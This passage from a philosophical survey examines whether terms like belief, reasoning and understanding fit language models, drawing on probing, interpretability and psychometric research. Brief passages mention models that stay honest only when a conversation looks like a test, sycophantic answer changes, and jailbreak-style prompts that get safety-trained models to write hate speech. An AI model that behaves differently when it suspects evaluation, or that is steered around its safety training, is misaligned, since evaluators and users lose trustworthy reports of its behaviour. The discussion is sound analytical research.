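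Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, draw up such a list for belief. They start from the difficulty of finding a model's beliefs by behavioural methods. Economists can pay a person 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if a claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false, where *x* is the probability she announces. She expects to earn the most by announcing the probability she really believes. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it. Its activations are open to inspection, however, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal marker of truth that the model uses to compute its output. They set four conditions, all of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

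- Accuracy: what a probe decodes from the representation should mostly be correct for statements about which the model ought to have true beliefs, such as "Paris is the capital of France".
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs should fit together logically. A high probability for "Paris is in France" should go with a low one for "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference.
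- Uniformity: the same way of decoding should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation in producing its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If a researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use.

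None of these is enough alone. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, which share other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence is also too weak. In 2022, Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels showing which statements were true, relying mainly on the requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to one. But the property "most Westerners believe this" comes close to meeting that requirement too, so the probe may find that property instead of truth.

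The hardest condition to test is whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Millière and Buckner compare a successful probe to a device that identifies letters thrown into a pond from the ripples they leave. The ripples carry the information, but the pond does nothing with it. For a grammatical property, researchers can rule this out by intervening, because they know which verb form should change. What should change when they alter a belief is less clear, because it depends on the model's aims. A model that aims to inform its user and one that aims to mislead him would both do better with true beliefs, but they would give different answers.

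Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity partly because a representation that varied from subject to subject would be hard to find and use. They accept that what counts as highly uniform will depend on the methods available. This is reasonable for engineers but awkward for a strict realist, who would say that a model's beliefs don't depend on what researchers can decode. If a model marked truth differently for each subject, the realist could say that it had beliefs but no single belief representation. Friedman and Duede go further and object to probing for belief at all.

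### The search for a truth direction

The 2022 probe by Burns and colleagues was an early attempt to find a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations for statements labelled true or false, and it did well on new statements from the same datasets.

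Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that these datasets contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences, the classifiers' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. It stayed low even when they trained the classifiers on some other negated sentences. A classifier could have passed the original test by learning only whether the words in a sentence usually go together, since "Paris", "capital" and "France" do so whether or not the sentence contains "not".

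Marks and Tegmark replied later in 2023 with simpler probes and carefully built datasets that included negations and conjunctions. They found directions in the model's activations that carried over to new topics and sentence structures. Altering the activations along these directions also changed how the model judged statements, which is evidence that the model uses them. But the direction for affirmative statements about cities appeared to differ from the one for negated statements. One of their hypotheses was that models represent truth separately for different types of statement.

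Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions were involved. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then approximately

τ*t*_G + τ*pt*_P,

where *t*_G is a general truth direction and *t*_P is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. This explains the earlier failure:

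1. For affirmative statements the expression becomes τ(*t*_G + *t*_P), so a probe trained only on these learns the direction *t*_G + *t*_P.
2. For negated statements it becomes τ(*t*_G − *t*_P).
3. Applying the probe to a negated statement means multiplying the two vectors, which gives τ(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²).
4. The probe is therefore right if *t*_G is longer, no better than chance if the two are equally long, and systematically wrong if *t*_P is longer.

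A probe that follows *t*_G alone should work for both types of sentence, which would satisfy uniformity, at least across negation.

Two studies from 2026 show limits to this solution. Both report results as AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

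Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four models instead of just one. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities scored almost 0 on negated ones between layers 4 and 10, then worked well in the middle layers. The lengths of the two directions account for this. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation in activations, and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and his co-authors had analysed, each explained about 33 per cent. In later layers, the general direction explained more, so the two-dimensional picture describes one stage in the model's processing.

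This gives realists some support, because it suggests that the model separates truth from sentence form as it processes a statement. But the general direction did not extend to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" and tested it on lists of five cities. It scored 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the low score. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

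Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested more kinds of truth in a 70-billion-parameter model: truth by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, and in moral judgements. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the data, including the sycophantic lies, did well on everything. Ying and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure to carry over doesn't prove there is no general direction, since the probe may have missed it. They also found directions that worked for only one kind of statement, and argue that general and specific directions coexist.

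They then tested whether a smaller model used these directions by steering it along each one as it answered 1,024 factual questions. Steering along most of the specific directions made the correct answer more likely relative to a wrong one, by about 5 per cent on average. Steering along the general direction made it about 7 per cent less likely. The effects are small, and the general direction also reflected sycophancy, which had little to do with the questions. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction may be only a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones may affect the model's answers. A probe could easily form such a combination in an activation space with thousands of dimensions.

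Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, offer realists better evidence. They had models answer questions, then asked them whether the answers were correct. A linear probe of the final layer scored 0.815 in telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but only 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" Jang and colleagues suspected that the new wording had changed how the model had to express its judgment, but not the judgment itself. They compared activations for the same answer under different instructions and found that the differences lay mostly in a few directions, typically eight. Removing those directions from the probe raised its score on the negated question to 0.802, close to the 0.805 of a probe trained on that question. In a similar test of judgments about whether a response was safe, the score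 rose from 0.480 to 0.891.

People can keep a belief while changing how they express it, so something that plays the role of belief should also stay the same when its expression changes. Jang and colleagues also steered models along the original probe direction, which pushed them towards judging answers correct. The push was five times stronger when the models had to reply "Yes" or "No" than when "B" meant correct and "A" meant incorrect. Because the steering used the original direction, it doesn't by itself show that the models use what remains after the correction.

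Researchers now have strong evidence that models' activations carry information about truth, and that some of the early failures came from mixing truth with the form of the question or sentence. They have weaker evidence of a belief representation in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, which requires a single representation to meet all four conditions. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, the most uniform direction was the one that failed the test of use. A realist can still hold that models have several belief-like states, each of which works in a different area, but a lie detector built for one area could then fail in another.

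### From truth to a whole psychology

Some realists want much more than a truth direction. In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are states that combine an attitude with a proposition, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the user to win a game. He proposes that the field aim for "thought logging", an automatic record of all of a system's relevant attitudes over time.

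Present methods fall well short of this. A probe can check for a belief only if a researcher has already chosen the proposition to test. Sparse autoencoders don't need a proposition chosen in advance, but they usually find concepts rather than propositions. Researchers can't tell from an active "Golden Gate Bridge" direction whether the model takes the bridge to be in San Francisco, intends to mention it, or has merely read its name. Models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but what they write may not match the computation that produces the answer.

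In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide the question into whether a model has internal representations of the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They take five conditions for representation from rival philosophical theories. A model's internal states must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

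Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves. By probing its activations, Li and colleagues could predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions and therefore have robust internal representations.

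Goldstein and Levinstein are much less certain about dispositions to act. A person who wants to catch a train walks faster when she is late and takes a taxi if the road is blocked, and her desire explains both actions. Attributing desires to a chatbot requires similar evidence that its outputs promote a goal as circumstances change. Goldstein and Levinstein find suggestive signs of this when models play games, but consider the question open. Since nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, a researcher could find an excellent representation of the world inside a model without having found a belief.

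### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz apply a similar approach to understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They treat understanding as seeing connections, an idea they take from Wittgenstein, and distinguish three tiers by what a model connects.

| Tier | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or images of the same thing | One direction for the Golden Gate Bridge |
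| State of the world | Concepts, to form facts that may change | Michael Jordan and "basketball player" |
| Principled | Many facts, through a general rule | A circuit that replaces memorised answers |

The evidence for conceptual understanding comes largely from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction that was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It was most active when the bridge was present, which suggests that "famous landmark" would be too broad a label. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought unrelated conversations back to the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction can affect the output, but a large artificial boost is a poor guide to how the model normally uses it. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that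 researchers still dispute whether sparse autoencoders find a model's own features or sometimes produce statistical artefacts.

Their example of principled understanding is "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Much later in training, its performance on new examples improves sharply as measures of its internal complexity fall. Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined one such network, a small transformer they had trained to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They found that it turned the numbers into angles, like positions on a dial, and combined them with trigonometric identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, so that one procedure replaced thousands of separate answers.

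This is one of the clearest cases for realists, since the researchers identified a procedure that explains why the network succeeds on sums it has never seen. But the network only does addition, a task with an exact definition, whereas "understanding" in a large model covers conversation, science and much more. On an ability-based account of understanding, the procedure Nanda and colleagues found causes the network's understanding, and only on a model-based account would it be the understanding itself.

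Beckmann and Queloz describe cases in which a model runs several mechanisms in parallel for the same task. They don't claim that models understand as people do, and they conclude that researchers should develop conceptions of understanding that fit these systems. They think the internal structures are real but are prepared to revise the human categories.

### Whether people can understand what they find

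All of this research presupposes that a network contains an explanation of its behaviour and that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate these assumptions. They argue that a network that has learned to handle new cases must have internal structure reflecting regularities in its training data, and that this structure is an implicit explanation of what the network does. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps match the activations at each layer. This is stricter than asking whether a circuit reproduces the model's outputs, because two programs can compute the same sums by different methods.

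People may still be unable to understand the structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a model relies on it and nobody can translate it into human terms. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the assumption that such concepts are not a serious obstacle. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. They present the principle as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true, though they think interpretability would face insurmountable obstacles if even the weak form were false.

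The adding network gives the conjecture some support. Hardly anyone would think of adding whole numbers by trigonometry, but mathematicians can follow the method once someone has worked it out, so an unfamiliar concept need not be alien. However, we can't generalise confidently from such successes, because researchers publish the mechanisms they have managed to understand. The circuits they find in language models also usually leave part of the behaviour unexplained. That remainder might be many small human-readable rules, alien concepts, or noise, and we can't tell which from its size.

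Nobody can yet test the principle properly, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave "explanatory complexity class" undefined and the weak form also needs a way to measure "most" of a model's important behaviour. They add that every explanation depends partly on the researcher's assumptions. Someone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that the model's concepts correspond to directions and that only a few are active at once.

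They also point out that interpretability researchers usually explain a single network, while capability tests usually measure a whole system, which may include a prompt, software tools and repeated calls to the network. If a system solves a problem by writing a program and running it, part of the cause of its score lies outside the network. A realist could say that the whole system reasons, but would then have to look beyond the network's activations for the cause of its success.

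Even if the strong principle were true, it would not establish that present capability terms name internal causes. People might learn new concepts that let them understand everything important a network does, and find that none of these concepts corresponded to "reasoning" or "belief". Conversely, a model could have a single internal cause of its success on every reasoning test, and people might never understand how that cause worked.

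## The view that capability terms are justified by behaviour alone

On the behavioural view, we have good grounds for saying "this model can reason" if the claim sums up what the model reliably does and helps us predict what it will do next, whether or not any circuit or direction inside it matches the word. The claim that a crane can lift ten tonnes is of the same sort. Builders understand it, can check it by loading the crane, and can use it to work out which jobs the crane can do. Yet no single part of the crane is that ability, which depends on the motor, the cable and the counterweight working together, and a crane of a different design may have it too.

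Defenders of this view accept that some mechanism produces the behaviour, just as Fodor accepted that every exchange of money is a physical event, but say nobody has to find a matching mechanism before using a capability term. They do have to explain which behaviour justifies the term, and counting correct answers is not enough.

### Succeeding when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man who correctly sorts every Ming dynasty vase in a collection from the forgeries. He may still be unable to detect forgeries, because he might have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he might be sorting them by condition when the forgeries happen to be shabbier. Models can succeed by accident too. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows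 from another largely by taking shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. By that rule, "The cat chased the dog" follows from "The dog chased the cat". When the researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

A model can also fail at something it is able to do, because the prompt was badly worded or because it refused. To deal with both problems, Harding and Sharadin adapt the old idea that a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. On their conditional analysis, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across test questions when its output is best explained by its being directed at the task. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities.

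They use "trying" as shorthand for the clause about the best explanation, so a model can try in their sense without having a will. They also propose a behavioural test. If a model is trying to do a task, its output should change when a researcher alters something that matters to the task and stay the same when she alters something that doesn't.

Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The output is correct, but the model is not adding. If a researcher changes 23 to 24, the output is still 57, so the model fails the first half of the test. Now suppose the user tells the model to answer every question with a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to answer 57 to 23 + 34. It will probably fail the second half, because its answer will change if the researcher replaces the plus sign with "plus", which leaves the sum unchanged. A model that always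 answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34, however the questions are worded, is adding incorrectly.

An evaluator who follows this analysis throws away the outputs that were not attempts and scores the rest. For example, a model might get 590 of 1,000 sums right, get 10 wrong and refuse the other 400. Its raw score is 59 per cent, but it got 98 per cent of the sums it tried right. The evaluator repeats the test under different background conditions, and the model has the capability if it is reliable under any of them. Harding and Sharadin add that the evidence is weaker when a model tries only a narrow range of questions.

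Their analysis accounts well for the effects of safety training. Developers often train models towards outputs that people prefer, which makes the models much less likely to write hate speech, but users can still get many of them to write it with a cleverly worded prompt. Harding and Sharadin argue that the training mostly changed how often the models try and left the ability in place.

A model that never tried to do something, whatever the prompt, would be a problem for Harding and Sharadin's analysis. It seems to have lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest requiring that some other action that would lead to success be available to the model. For example, a model might produce hate speech by writing dialogue for a racist character. They measure how available an action is by the probability that the model produces text that counts as performing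 it. This gives the right answer for the model that never tries, but it makes ability depend partly on what the model is likely to do, and the analysis was supposed to keep the two separate.

The test for trying works well for addition because arithmetic determines which changes matter. It is harder to apply to reasoning. Suppose a researcher replaces "cats" with an invented word in a syllogism. The answer should stay the same if reasoning means using content-independent procedures, but the change may matter a great deal if reasoning includes judgements of similarity. The conditional analysis therefore explains what it is to have a capability that has already been defined, but the definition has to come from elsewhere.

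### Defining "reasoning" by its relations

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, looks for a definition of capabilities in the theory of psychological testing. He finds Borsboom's causal account, which requires reasoning to be a real cause of the scores, too demanding for language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Interpretability researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. Freiesleben thinks capability terms can still help people describe and predict what models do without naming anything inside them. He therefore thinks it goes too far to conclude, as a strict realist could, that benchmarks don't measure capabilities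 at all.

The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane avoided the question of whether constructs exist. On their inferential account, validating a test means giving evidence for a particular interpretation and use of its scores. Suppose a hospital wants to use reasoning scores to choose a model that will summarise patients' notes. Its staff would need evidence that high-scoring models write good summaries and, on Messick's version, that choosing models this way has acceptable consequences. They would not need to decide whether reasoning is a real attribute. Freiesleben objects that this account offers too little help in working out what "reasoning" means. If the hospital only wants good summaries, it could test the models on summaries and do without the word "reasoning".

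Freiesleben prefers an account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the web of its expected relations to other constructs and to observations. Anxiety, for example, tends to rise before an exam, goes with a fast pulse and poor sleep, and is mostly unrelated to height. Someone who knew enough of these relations would know what "anxiety" meant without knowing what anxiety is in the brain. On this account, a questionnaire measures anxiety if its scores show the expected pattern.

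His worked example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels:

- Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, solving a syllogism or planning several steps ahead.
- Broad capabilities, such as reasoning, processing speed and working memory, which is the capacity to hold information in mind and use it.
- A general factor, *g*, which accounts for the tendency of people who are good at one of these things to be good at the others.

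To test reasoning in language models, an evaluator starts with benchmarks for the narrow tasks. One item might ask for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. She checks that each benchmark covers its task properly and agrees with other benchmarks for the same task. Then she combines the results into a weighted average,

*R* = *w*₁*T*₁ + *w*₂*T*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*T*ₙ,

where each *T* is a task score and each *w* is its weight. If three tasks have equal weight and a model scores 90, 80 and 70 per cent, *R* is 80.

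On Freiesleben's account, she can't yet call *R* a reasoning score. She first has to calculate *R* and scores for other capabilities across many models, then compare the correlations with those in the network. *R* should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the correlations match, *R* measures reasoning relative to this network.

Freiesleben acknowledges that the theory describes people rather than AI systems, but gives two reasons for starting with it. First, psychologists have tested it more thoroughly than its rivals. Second, people who hear that a model reasons well will expect from it what they would expect from a person who reasons well, and a definition taken from human psychology keeps the technical term close to those expectations.

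In some studies, models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which suggests a mismatch with the human theory. The evaluator can't determine from the scores alone whether her benchmarks or the theory is at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for validating them are still immature. This is a reasonable first step, but if she always blamed the benchmarks, no evidence could count against the theory, since she could keep redesigning her tests until they produced the human pattern. There is also reason to doubt that this pattern holds for language models. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, which may be why their reasoning depends so much on working memory. A language model can draw on everything in its context window, the text it processes at one time, so its reasoning might not depend on working memory in the same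 way.

This objection is weaker against Freiesleben's point about expectations than against his point about evidence. If users expect a strong reasoner to keep track of details and a model doesn't, they need to know. But the mismatch is then information about the model, and the evaluator should report it rather than try to remove it. Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may end up different from the human one, and that revising the network changes the meaning of "reasoning".

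Borsboom objects that even strong correlations are never enough for validity. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, for example, so reasoning and working memory could rise together even if they have little to do with each other. Freiesleben replies that if reasoning is an internal cause, the expected correlations should be among its effects, so evaluators have to check for them in any case. If there is no such cause, he thinks the correlations still give us some justification for using the vocabulary of human psychology. A realist can accept that evaluators have to check for the correlations, but not that they help justify the vocabulary when there is no internal cause.

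### Belief, acceptance and context

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers shouldn't start by looking for beliefs inside a model. They ask how anyone could tell a belief from an acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman describes as treating a claim as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A woman planning an outdoor wedding may accept that it will rain and hire a marquee, even though she believes it will probably stay dry. If she were planning a picnic, she would have ignored the same chance of rain. Her acceptance depends on what is at stake, while her belief should change only if the evidence does.

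An internal state that worked like acceptance could pass most of the tests that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief. It would guide behaviour, could cover many subjects, and would have to be fairly consistent. To distinguish it from belief, a researcher has to change the stakes and the evidence one at a time, keeping the other the same. A standard set of true and false sentences about cities changes neither the stakes nor the evidence. Friedman and Duede conclude that current probes are too coarse to distinguish the two states.

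This is a strong criticism of the datasets but a weaker one of probes. A researcher could write prompts in which the stakes vary and apply the same probe to each, much as Jang and colleagues varied the way a model had to express its judgement. Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself, which leaves open that someone could do it. As their main point implies, the researcher would still need the behavioural distinction between belief and acceptance before designing it.

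Supporters of this view take an example from "Neuroscience Needs Behavior", a 2017 paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. When two of them meet, each adjusts its field so that they don't jam each other. Scientists mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. By watching the fish catch prey, they later realised that such wide signals are mainly a form of communication, whereas prey produce narrow, local ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

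The fish research is good evidence that scientists should study natural behaviour before and during the search for a mechanism, but not that they can do without the mechanism, since they found one. Friedman and Duede want to go further with language models. They suggest answering many practical questions by observing models in conversations with different prompts, tools and amounts of earlier text, and largely setting aside whether the models have mental states.

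Their best example is a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models about moral and political issues and then gave them a related choice. A model might say whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices had shifted when they were asked again. Anyone who deploys a model for long conversations needs to know this, whatever was happening inside the model. The finding doesn't establish that the models' beliefs changed, because they might have accepted a new view only for that conversation. Friedman and Duede point out that the result can be reported without the word "belief", so it supports studying behaviour more than it supports using the term.

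### A rhyme planned in advance

Friedman and Duede make a similar argument about intentions, using research by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic on how Claude writes rhyming couplets. The Anthropic researchers use a method called circuit tracing. They make a simplified copy of the model by replacing parts of the network with separately trained components that imitate those parts' outputs using far fewer active units. They can then label these units, which they call features, and follow the connections between them. Output features are the ones that directly raise or lower the probability of particular words.

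When Claude writes the second line of a couplet, output features for a possible final word can be active long before the word appears, and they influence the words in between. In Friedman and Duede's version of the example, it looks as though the model has decided to end on the word "hat" and is writing towards it.

The philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether such a state is an intention. He uses another of Bratman's accounts, on which an intention aims to make the world match its content. It can concern something distant and leave details open. It also involves commitment, so someone who has formed an intention stops deliberating, doesn't start again without a reason, and fits her other plans around it. Williams thinks output features plausibly have the right aim, and they can concern a word at least ten tokens ahead. He is less sure that they involve commitment, because "cat" may also influence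 how the model writes the line, which often fits both endings. Someone who had settled on "hat" would presumably have stopped considering "cat". Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

Friedman and Duede reply that people often plan with a fallback in mind. Someone who intends to eat at a certain restaurant may prefer it partly because there are others on the same street if the first is full. Those other restaurants affect her plan, but she still intends to eat at the first. Claude may be committed to "hat" in the same way, with "cat" as its fallback. Friedman and Duede argue that studying the features in isolation can't rule out this reading, though they don't insist that it is correct.

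The two readings predict different behaviour when the context changes. If "cat" is a fallback, the model should keep to "hat" unless something rules it out, such as an instruction not to mention clothing. If the model hasn't settled on either word, small, irrelevant changes to the prompt should often switch the ending. Testing these predictions would require the varied contexts that Friedman and Duede ask for. But nobody could have thought of the test from reading the finished couplet, which ends in only one of the two words. The researchers learned of the other word's influence by examining the model's internal activity.

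Williams's other candidate for an intention is the function vector. To make one, a researcher gives a model several examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and combines the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most to its success. The resulting vector can cause the model to perform the task. Williams argues that function vectors can represent a task abstractly. However, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal (pointing in almost unrelated directions) when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. It also found that a different set of vectors was more stable across formats. These results support the demand for varied contexts, which the study met by using interpretability tools.

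### Deep and shallow concepts

How far behaviour can justify a capability term may depend on the term. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) distinguishes deep psychological concepts, which apply only if the right sort of mechanism is at work, from shallow ones, which apply largely regardless of the mechanism. Mental imagery is a deep concept. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, but they can still do tasks that other people do by picturing things, such as rotating an object in the mind, though they tend to be slower and more accurate. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with an unusual type of imagery.

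Shevlin considers belief relatively shallow. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we judge from her behaviour over a long period that she believes eating meat is wrong. Some realists disagree. Fodor, for example, thought that having a belief means standing in a certain relation to an internal representation with the right structure, so a system could behave exactly like a believer and have no beliefs.

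Shevlin suggests that the disagreement is partly about what each side wants to explain. A biologist explaining vision in vertebrates will include the type of light-sensitive cell that vertebrates use, but one explaining vision in all animals will leave it out, because insects use another type. Similarly, a psychologist of human belief can insist on human mechanisms, while someone interested in intelligent systems generally can look for what people and language models share. He accepts that they may share nothing useful.

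Capability terms vary in depth too. "Can do arithmetic" is shallow, since it applies even to a pocket calculator. "Reasoning" is fairly shallow if it only means solving certain problems, but Boghossian's and Shea's definitions both make it deep. An evaluator who defends "reasoning" by behaviour alone must therefore be using the shallow sense. Readers who take her to mean the deep sense will draw conclusions about the model's internal mechanisms that her tests don't support.

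### Studying complex systems from the top down

Another reason not to wait for mechanisms is that they may be too complicated for anyone to find. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, makes this argument by comparing large models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule in the atmosphere. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and it seems unlikely that anyone could compress them into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They found a group of components that seemed responsible, but those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

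These are good reasons to doubt that we will ever have a short and complete explanation of a large model, but weaker reasons to doubt that we can explain some of its behaviour, because a short explanation of one behaviour doesn't require the whole model to be simple. The commentary recommends representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. This method still examines the model's internals, though at a coarser level, so the commentary's alternative isn't purely behavioural.

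The comparison with meteorology also gives no special support to existing capability terms. Meteorologists use air pressure because it helps them forecast the weather, and most people had never heard of it before scientists learned to measure it. In a top-down science of language models, "reasoning" might turn out to be equally useful, or researchers might need terms nobody has thought of yet.

### Differences that the tests miss

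Evaluators can run only a finite number of tests, so two models that behave alike on all of them may behave differently elsewhere. For example, one model might have memorised every sum of two numbers below 1,000, while another uses a general method. Addition tests within that range can't distinguish them. Honesty is a more worrying case, because one model may tell the truth in all circumstances and another only when a conversation looks like a test. If all the evaluators' conversations look like tests, the two models will get the same score, and evaluators who call both honest will be wrong about the second.

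One reply is to use better tests. Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. For example, four-digit sums are a severe test of whether the first model has a general method. Friedman and Duede accept that a pass in one context may not carry over to another, and they regard this caution as a merit. But an evaluator can only design a severe test to rule out an alternative she has thought of. When she tests for honesty, she knows the alternative, but it is hard to write a conversation that the model can't recognise as a test.

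She could also make a narrower claim. Harding and Sharadin point out that Kevin could do a good job for an auctioneer who only ever showed him vases he had already memorised. He would have the ability in that setting, though not in general. A model that has memorised the answers to a company's usual questions can likewise answer those questions. This is enough as long as the questions stay the same, but they rarely do for a chatbot that anyone can use.

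The best reply separates what a capability claim means from the evidence for it. On this view, a capability consists in what a model would do, including in untested situations, but evidence for it can come from anywhere. An engineer who X-rays a crane's arm, for example, is gathering evidence about what the crane can lift. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour always fits more than one explanation, and that finding the best one may require looking inside the model and intervening on its representations. Someone who gives this reply can still say that "reasoning" needs no matching internal part, but not that behaviour provides all the evidence for a capability.

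None of these replies helps if two systems would behave alike in every possible situation. Harding and Sharadin concede that their behavioural test could not distinguish "genuine" understanding from a perfect imitation of it. If understanding is a shallow concept, there is no difference between the two. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say, and he thought it was obvious that the machine had no intelligence at all. People who agree with him are using a deep concept, and behaviour can't settle whether it applies.

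Usually the difference would eventually show up in behaviour, and then looking inside helps only if we know how what we see will affect that behaviour. The engineer can predict the collapse because she knows how cracks spread in cold steel. Interpretability researchers seldom know this much about a circuit, and they too have tested it on only a finite number of inputs.

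## The view that the categories must be revised or replaced

Realists and defenders of the behavioural view mostly keep the capability terms inherited from psychology and everyday speech. Revisionists suspect that these terms misclassify what language models do. Much of their case comes from neuroscience, where researchers have debated since the early 2000s whether to revise psychology's categories based on brain scans.

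### Brain regions with several jobs

A cognitive ontology is the set of categories into which a science divides mental capacities. One theory of reading, for example, has separate processes for sounding words out and for recognising them whole. In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston pointed out that scans often don't show the separate brain region for each process that one might expect if the categories were right. Naming pictures, telling Braille patterns apart and deciding whether words rhyme involve different processes on any traditional theory, yet they activate the same regions. Conversely, what such theories treat as one process can activate very different regions.

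Michael Anderson attributes the overlap to neural reuse, in which the brain combines existing regions in new ways instead of developing a new region for each skill. People have been reading for only about five thousand years, so a region for it is unlikely to have evolved. If Anderson is right, psychologists may have no word for what a region contributes to reading. Some revisionists compared psychology to alchemy, much as Churchland had compared beliefs to phlogiston.

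A mismatch between a capability category and a system's internal mechanisms doesn't by itself discredit the category. Nobody expects to find a brain region for the tennis forehand, because it combines seeing, timing and movement, but the word is still useful to a coach. Revisionists also need a better replacement, just as chemists had one when they gave up phlogiston.

The overlap does weaken a common way of interpreting scans, which Russell Poldrack called reverse inference in 2006. Suppose a region becomes active while people make moral choices, and earlier studies associated that region with emotion. It is tempting to conclude that these people used emotion to choose. To see how strong the inference is, take some invented numbers. The region is active in 80 per cent of cases that involve emotion and 30 per cent of cases that don't, and before the scan both possibilities were equally likely.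 Among 100 cases of each type, the region is active in 80 with emotion and 30 without, so the probability of emotion given activity is

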